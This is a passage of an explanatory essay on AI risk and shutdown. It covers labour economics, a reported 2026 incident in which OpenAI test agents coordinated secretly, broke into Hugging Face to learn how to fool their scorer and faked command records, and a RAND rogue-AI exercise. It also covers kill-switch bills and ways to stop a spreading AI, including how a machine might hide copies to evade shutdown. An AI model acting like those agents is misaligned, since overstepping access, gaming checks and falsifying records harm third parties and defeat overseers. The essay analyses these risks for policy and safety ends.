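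The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He argues that computing power may be so valuable for other work that using it to replace most people would be a waste. In the example, reports would then sell for much more than a cent. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. Jobs might also change too quickly for people to learn them.

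Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do all economically valuable work. No worker could earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. As computing power grew, workers' share of income would shrink towards zero. However, average wages would be higher than before, provided that computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. Restrepo reasons that workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so they would not accept less.

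That zone would need land and energy, which the machines might also want. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks AI would help increase the supply of both. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) expects land and energy to become the limiting factors in the long run. He puts the chance that wages fall too low to live on at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that people wouldn't necessarily starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

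Horses had no such income. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull carts, but the work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, though far fewer of them. Humans are better placed than horses because they own property and can vote for welfare payments. But after an AI takeover, those protections would last only as long as the machine respected them.

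Comparative advantage wouldn't make a superintelligence respect human lives or property. As *Comparative advantage and AI* observes, the theorem assumes that each side can refuse to trade and be left alone, so it doesn't rule out that one side would gain more by killing the other and taking its property. European colonists traded furs and tools with Native Americans for centuries but still took their land. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that a machine would trade with people who already had guarantees against seizure, but that trading wouldn't make people without those guarantees any more secure.

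Stock thinks people have already made themselves useful enough for a superintelligence to keep. They build data centres and power stations, mine rare minerals and compete to make AI more capable, without a machine threatening them. A superintelligence could hardly find better servants, he writes, and they are cheap. This argument is persuasive while machines depend on human labour, as they did in 2026. But many of these people are working on robots and software that would do their jobs. Once a robot costs less than a worker, a machine that valued people only for their labour would have no reason to keep them.

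### Ignored but not safe

People can do great harm to creatures they have nothing against. American farmers spray their maize and soya fields to kill weeds, including milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. The number of monarchs wintering in Mexico has fallen by around 80% since the 1990s, and many researchers think the loss of milkweed is one of the main causes.

Humans depend on farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. A machine could upset all three by using enough energy, because nearly all the energy machinery uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts. If a machine generated 100 times as much on Earth from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, or roughly 3°C. A machine that started at 20 terawatts and doubled its energy use every year would reach that point in less than seven years.

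Solar power would add much less heat but would take up land. To supply the same 2,000 terawatts, panels that were 20% efficient would have to cover about 50 million square kilometres, slightly more than all the world's farms and pastures. Collectors in space would take up no land but might block Earth's sunlight. If the machine doubled their number every year and spread them evenly around the Sun, Earth would have lost 3% of its sunlight five years before the swarm was complete, enough to cool the planet by several degrees if the loss lasted.

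Long before any of this, an indifferent machine could ruin people by taking over the systems they rely on. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning that a machine short of energy could seize the electric grid, which would be enough to bring down civilisation. The machine could do this harm without wanting a blackout, just by giving its own data centres priority over hospitals and water pumps.

A machine could do as much damage by leaving. Stock describes how a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people could serve them well for 100 years, until it ran their factories, homes, transport and trade, and then switch itself off. In his story this is a deliberate plan, but a machine that lost interest in people and moved to space would leave them in the same position. People could survive being ignored only if they could still grow food and run a power grid without the machine.

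### What evidence could bear on it

Defenders of the indifference argument can conclude that people would be safe only if they assume that the machine's activities would stay small or far away, or that it would care enough to work around people. Opponents have to assume that at least one powerful machine would expand near people and that no machine able to stop it would care enough to do so.

History offers precedents, though none fits well. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looks at cases such as the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. Australia lost more than four-fifths of its kinds of large mammal, while Africa, where animals had evolved alongside people, lost fewer than a fifth. Researchers still argue over how much of this was due to climate. Where people were responsible, they were often hunting the animals for food rather than ignoring them. The precedents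 suggest that a more capable newcomer can be deadly without hatred, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would be.

Researchers could test more directly whether AI agents stop acquiring resources when they have enough. They could give an agent a goal it can finish, leave spare money and computing power within reach, and see whether it takes them. The copying tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tendency to take more than a goal requires varies between models, so developers may be able to influence it.

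If AI became able to do most jobs and people's pay still kept up with the cost of food and housing, that would be evidence that people were still useful, and Smith's view would look stronger. But it would be weak evidence about what a machine would do once it no longer had to pay people.

Slight kindness is hard to test because a model that expects people to be watching has a reason to appear kind. Researchers could give a model many tasks it could finish slightly sooner by harming a bystander who had no influence over its reward. They could measure how much delay the model accepted to avoid the harm, train it further on tasks that rewarded only speed, and then measure again. If its concern for the bystander survived that training, Christiano's argument would be stronger. If the concern disappeared, a superintelligence trained mainly to get results might not have even the trillionth part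 of kindness that his argument requires.

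## Noticing the danger and deciding to act

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would be kind, so people would need to be able to stop one. Before using a kill switch, somebody would have to notice the danger, trace it to a particular AI system and have the authority to shut that system down. OpenAI could have halted its hacking tests weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff had seen warning signs but did not realise how serious they were.

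### Why no procedure can check every program

The safest way to notice danger would be to examine a machine before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem.

In 1936 Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so a perfect predictor can't exist.

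Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm:

1. Suppose somebody has a harm checker that is right about every program.
2. Take any program, T, that runs in isolation and so can't harm anyone. Nobody knows whether T will ever finish.
3. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people only if T finishes, so the harm checker's verdict on it reveals whether T finishes.
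5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such checker can exist.

A superintelligence could run any program, so the result applies to it too. But the paper's title overstates the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as contained only if its controllers block it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow everything else. Controllers willing to block some harmless actions could refuse anything they couldn't prove safe. The theorem does not rule this out, though they would lose some of the machine's benefits.

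The theorem also doesn't rule out checking particular programs, but this can be hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that do as much work as possible before stopping. In 2016 mathematicians still did not know whether about 40 programs for an idealised computer with five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration settled every remaining case in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. The work took decades, even though these programs are far smaller than anything on a phone. The problem becomes much harder with one more state. A six-state program discovered in 2010 stops only after a number of steps with more than 36,000 digits.

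Engineers already prove that some larger programs behave correctly, including ones that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this could work for a superintelligence, because its input would be the state of the whole world. This practical objection is more serious than the theorem. To prove a machine harmless, somebody would have to define harm mathematically and predict how people would respond to everything the machine did. Verifying a small program that limits the machine, such as one that halts an agent after 10,000 actions, would be much easier, because the program works the same way whatever the agent is doing.

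Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because no general procedure can recognise intelligence in every program. People can still learn a great deal by testing a machine, but it could deliberately do badly to seem weak, so in practice they would have to watch what it did.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks software through an assigned flaw and retrieves a secret value. Most used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses on its products so that the test would measure what the models could do. The controls meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet failed.

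METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been using the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest.

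The agents' purpose was to do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret values without using the assigned flaws. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that its automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were worried about, and the attack did not improve their scores.

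The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. The report also gives the dates on which people had a chance to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not grasp its importance |
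| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed an internal service, and staff found signs that an intruder had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some flaws, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
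| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the test |
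| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys that it had found | The two companies matched their evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is the last step. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

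### Why the early warnings did not stop the tests

Nearly eight weeks passed between the late-May observations and the alarm that led OpenAI to stop the test. Several people had seen parts of the problem but treated them as separate faults. In June, the on-call staff saw agents probing a network and attributed it to the hacking test the agents were taking. In July, the security team repaired a service that had been broken into, without realizing that the agents were using it to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

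False alarms make this kind of mistake likely. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and ten of them do something dangerous. A monitor that caught all ten but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless agents would raise about 1,010 alarms a day. About 1% would be real, and staff who had investigated hundreds of false ones might well dismiss the next. The company could use AI to sort the alarms, but it would then have to trust that AI.

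The three outside investigators, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had the same difficulty. During six days at OpenAI, they collected about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that it tried to protect the attackers, but investigators of a more serious incident would need a model they had better reason to trust.

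Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate, because agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in about 7% of them. The examples it found were small tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed better-hidden ones. The agents showed little sign of disguising their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. These often described the cheating openly, so they were among the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

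OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses on its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, and it is now using much more computing power to monitor chains of thought. This should help with models that write down their plans, but a superintelligence might not write them down if it knew people were reading. Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

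The incident is strong evidence that a leading AI company can overlook dangerous behaviour on its own computers. These agents were fairly easy to notice, because they crashed a service, left thousands of messages and attacked a company that was watching its network and soon cut them off. A superintelligence that wanted to stay hidden would presumably be harder to notice. However, OpenAI was running the tests without its usual monitoring, which made detection harder than it needed to be.

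OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down everything running that family of research models. On 29 July they found and shut down another version, which had been little used. They had missed it even though it was inside their own company and there was no sign that the model had hidden itself.

### Harm without hostility

Nothing in the published evidence suggests that the agents wanted to hurt people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it explored what it could do. In the cases METR saw, the reasons agents gave for planning to tamper with their transcripts concerned only the automatic scorer, not people. The incident is therefore not an example of a threat judgement.

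The incident is better evidence for the fear that a machine could do harm while pursuing something else. Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unauthorised. They went ahead because they thought the information would help them and the other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

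Training may have encouraged this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had produced increasingly complex cheating, which the training then reinforced. If this explanation is right, developers may be able to prevent such behaviour by changing what they reward. However, METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

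### How far a company can vouch for its models

After the incident, Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It rated the risk as low as of July 2026, up from very low in its previous report.

METR examined this claim in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the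 public evidence suggested.

A model can be safe because it can't cause a catastrophe or because it won't. METR's conclusion rests mostly on the models' limits, so it will hold only until their abilities grow. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a company using them might keep reporting a low risk after it had risen. A company's reassurance about today's models is therefore little evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are secretly hostile, and METR did not claim that they are.

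### Who is attacking?

OpenAI could identify the attackers in July because they were its own agents and it had the records. A government facing a large attack might not know whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal group or a machine acting alone. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that studied this problem.

RAND ran the exercise four times in 2025 with different players, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Each run lasted about two hours and had two turns.

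In the first turn, the players learned of a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

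The players' choices in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- **China:** They regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving against Taiwan.
- **Terrorists:** They wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI:** They wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

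The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help in securing the world's networks, so a wrong guess about the attacker could have been disastrous. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive measures. A superintelligence might exploit this by planting evidence that pointed to a foreign government, since two nuclear powers preparing to fight each other would have less attention to spare for it.

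The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending power systems and military communications, and isolating data centres the attacker might have entered. But they doubted the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to switch off only those, and many of the machines belonged to private companies or came from abroad. They asked for better tools to trace AI attacks, a response plan written in advance, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. They could not agree whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines.

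Four short exercises can't show how often a real government would blame the wrong attacker. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and the players got the right answer after a week, which real officials might not. The exercises are better evidence of how experienced people would reason. All four groups found that they couldn't choose a response with any confidence until they knew who had attacked. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in Congress, addresses part of this problem. It would ask a US standards agency to write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

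### How sure people should be before they act

Even when officials know which system is responsible, they may be unsure how dangerous it is. Shutting it down would cause some harm, but waiting for certainty could be fatal. A simple rule is to shut a system down when the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm a shutdown would prevent, exceeds the harm the shutdown would cause.

Suppose pausing OpenAI's test in June would have cost $100,000 and could have prevented a break-in costing $10 million. The pause would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above 1%. Now suppose shutting down a widely used model would cost hospitals and businesses $1 billion and might prevent $10 billion of damage. The chance of that damage would have to be above 10% to justify the shutdown. People who run internal tests can therefore reasonably stop them on weak evidence, while those who might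 shut down a public service need stronger evidence.

The rule gives little guidance when the possible harm is human extinction. If the harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it would justify any shutdown, and an official could use this reasoning to switch off any AI system at any time. A law therefore has to specify what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown and who decides.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

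Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the main American proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The House bill, H.R. 9917, would apply to an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

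These companies would have to keep the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the systems down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them. The department could order a company to act if any of the following had happened outside a structured test:

- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down.
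- It did something its developer or operator had not intended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one user's account to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so the model could be run again even after a complete shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also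 challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a year of defiance would cost up to $7.3 billion. That is a serious threat to most companies, but a company that expected to earn trillions from superintelligence might be tempted to pay.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part in the break-in. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a test no longer counts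 as one once an AI system gets out of it. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model either.

Another weakness is that the department could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. Some of the triggers, such as interfering with a shutdown, could come before anyone was hurt, but officials could not act just because a disaster seemed likely. A 15-day deadline for reports is also long compared with the three days in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. However, its reporting law doesn't let the state order a shutdown.

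WLRN reports that a rival bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act before a disaster, but officials would have to rely on a prediction that the company could dispute. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing some new rules on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that give more protection.

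An attempt to rush a kill-switch bill through the Senate failed in September. As of late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, though Democrats will control Congress from January and some Republicans also want tighter rules.

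### A shutdown without a kill-switch law

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it withdrew the models everywhere. The department acted because the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, could hack computers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*.

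The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The newsletter essay *The Captured Exception*, by harmoniousdiscourse, describes the order as a single page that no court had reviewed. It says that the ban covered Anthropic's own engineers who were not US citizens, and that both models were offline by midnight. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

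The withdrawal shows that a government can take a commercial model away from its users within hours if the company cooperates. It is not evidence that a government could stop a machine that resisted, because Anthropic still had the weights and neither model tried to stay online. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues, in the article that Small Wars Journal summarises, that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it or by what standard. The order was also written to apply to foreigners but led to a shutdown for everyone.

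### Misuse and false assurance

A government with the power to shut down dangerous AI could also use it to threaten a company whose leaders criticised the government, or to favour a competitor. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to blacklist Anthropic under a law normally used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

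The AI Kill Switch Act has some protection against this, since the department could act only after an incident of a listed kind and would have to explain its order to Congress. But one of the listed incidents is an AI system pursuing an unintended goal outside testing, which is broad enough to cover many ordinary faults. A company could lose customers for days or weeks before a court heard its case. Suspending every order until a court had ruled would prevent this but give a dangerous machine time to spread. A fairer compromise might let emergency orders take effect at once and expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them.

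In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is more critical, as its title suggests. Hackers who gained control of a switch could shut down a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. A switch could also give a machine more reason to fear a shutdown, and so to attack first, as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar.

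Other critics worry that a kill switch would make people feel safer than they are. TechRound calls a legal switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control", and notes that a dangerous capability may already have spread beyond the developer's reach. The bill would do nothing about copies running on other people's computers. Officials might also hesitate to use the switch, and Hinton expects a superintelligence to talk them out of it.

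This objection is a reason not to rely on the law alone. A legal duty to keep a working switch would still help against AI systems that run only on their developers' computers, as the most capable American models normally do. It would also make companies decide in advance who can use the switch. At OpenAI in June, the decision whether to act fell to on-call staff who had little reason to think they were seeing anything more than a hacking test.

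The law would also depend on the people in office. Under Lieu's bill, a member of the president's cabinet would give the order to shut down a rogue AI. WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed as a hoax the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world. His administration acted within days of the release of Anthropic's models when it was worried about what foreigners might do with them, but it might respond much more slowly to a warning that the AI itself was the danger.

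## Shutting it down: from a power switch to the whole internet

How hard a shutdown order would be to carry out depends mostly on how far the AI has spread. Staff can cut the power to one data centre within minutes, but nobody has a tested way to remove an AI from computers all over the world.

### One building

Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that stopping a rogue AI "could be trivially easy" if it is running in a single building. Somebody could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access.

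To shut down a large data centre, staff would have to disconnect the mains supply and the batteries and generators that take over automatically when it fails. They would need to do this by hand, because a machine that had taken over the building's control software might otherwise switch the power back on.

Cutting the network connection instead would leave the machine running but stop it from sending out copies of itself or directing anything outside. Investigators could also examine the computers' memory, which a power cut would erase. Cutting the power is safer if the machine might have another way out, such as a mobile phone connection or a staff member willing to help it.

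Suddenly shutting down an AI can be dangerous if it is running physical equipment. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI with older technologies that people have had to learn to stop safely. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the equipment down in a set order. A water company that let an AI run its pumps would likewise need people ready to take over before it cut the AI's power.

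People may also fail to use an easy switch. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past a marked stop button without pressing it, and the man died ten days later. Data-centre operators would have stronger reasons to hesitate, because cutting the power would stop all their customers' work. Vermeer told USA Today that using the switch might not be rational for a company that wasn't liable for the damage caused by leaving the machine on.

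### A company or a country

Switching off one data centre would not stop a popular model, because companies already run such models in several, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes. A company can instead block all access to a model, as Anthropic did in June when the US government acted against two of its models. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Blocking customers stops only what goes through the company's own service. Staff would also have to stop internal tests and training, find any copies on rented computers, and lock away the backups so that nobody could restart the model. In July, OpenAI took six days to notice that it had missed one version of its research model.

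The company might also need the systems it was shutting down. In October 2021 a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Engineers couldn't use their normal tools to fix the problem, so they had to go to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. A company that wanted a dependable kill switch would put its emergency controls on a separate network and keep trained staff close to the machines.

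Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible responses into three classes according to how much they would disrupt society:

- **Class 0** covers closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and shutting down at most one data centre.
- **Class 1** covers shutting down groups of data centres, disconnecting parts of the network and disabling robots.
- **Class 2** covers shutting down power supplies and factories over a wide area, which would almost certainly be a catastrophe in itself.

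Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, similar to the trading halts on stock exchanges, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. If a circuit breaker fails, it should disconnect the systems instead of leaving them running. If a machine is deliberately resisting, he recommends going up the classes one step at a time, with more senior officials authorising each step. Nobody would relax a step until they had checked that the threat was gone.

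Governments have disconnected whole countries before. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered the main internet providers to shut down. There were only a few large ones, and most of the country's connections disappeared within about an hour. They stayed off for five days. But one provider, which served the stock exchange, kept working for most of that time, and some people dialled into foreign providers by telephone. The government was trying to stop crowds from organising, whereas a superintelligence might need only one of the connections that remained.

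Few laws prepare for a shutdown on this scale. Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when a system could restart. He also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that in about 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it. None of the incidents involved a superintelligence, but they suggest that people are poorly prepared to stop even ordinary AI systems.

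### Switching everything back on

After a shutdown, people would have to get rid of the machine before restoring power and connections, or it could start again. Gruetzemacher calls this step threat neutralisation. He describes how a machine might prepare for it by splitting its weights among many household devices and leaving behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program detected that the emergency measures were ending, it would reassemble the machine, which would have learned from its first defeat.

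Finding every copy would become much harder as the number of copies grew. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. They would have about a 90% chance of finding all the copies if there were ten (0.99¹⁰), but only about one chance in 23,000 if there were 1,000. The real chance could be better or worse, since the same search method may find all similar copies or miss them all.

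A missed copy would be dangerous only if it could get enough computing power to run, so people could reopen hospitals and shops before searching every device, as long as they kept control of the large data centres. This would not work against a superintelligence that could run on home computers. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest solution would then be to leave the networks off indefinitely or replace the hardware, but he doubts that people would accept this unless the damage was already enormous.

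### Nuclear explosions in space

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways to fight an AI that has already spread around the world. He assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take quickly without other countries' help.

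The most destructive of the three is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The fastest part of the pulse can reach up to about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. At that strength, a wire one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin many small components.

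Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce it to about a tenth, so the same wire behind them would pick up only 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help. Without setting off a real pulse, nobody can predict how many computers would fail. In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific knocked out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Modern electronics are more delicate than those of 1962, but the computers that matter most to a large AI are inside solid buildings.

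A bigger bomb would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off. Exploding the bomb higher up would spread the pulse over a larger area but weaken it. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

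15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Nobody knows how long this takes, and a machine could use the gaps to move or protect itself.

Vermeer says this option would make sense only under four assumptions. The pulses would have to disable enough of the machine's hardware, and the United States would need enough suitable weapons and missiles. The attack would have to hurt the machine more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers would have to not retaliate, even though the launches would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold.

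Nuclear electromagnetic pulses would probably do more damage to power grids than to well-protected computers. Losing the grid might stop the superintelligence, but it would also leave people without electricity. If officials knew which data centres it was using, they could cut the power to those buildings with far less harm. They would need the pulses most when they did not know where it was, and would then have to cover the largest area.

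### Turning off the internet

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but the internet has no central switch. It consists of many separate networks, and Vermeer considers three ways of breaking the links between them.

One way to shut down the internet is to attack routing, the system by which networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these networks probably belong to companies outside the United States, and nobody publishes an official list of them. Monitoring systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and reverse it. The five main registries of a newer routing security system could in principle serve as central switches, but few networks have adopted that system.

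Another option is to attack the domain name system, which converts names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this approach more practical. However, the 13 servers exist as nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Even then, a machine that had stored the numerical addresses could still use the internet while people were unable to open a website.

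The third way is to disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic, and he considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available.

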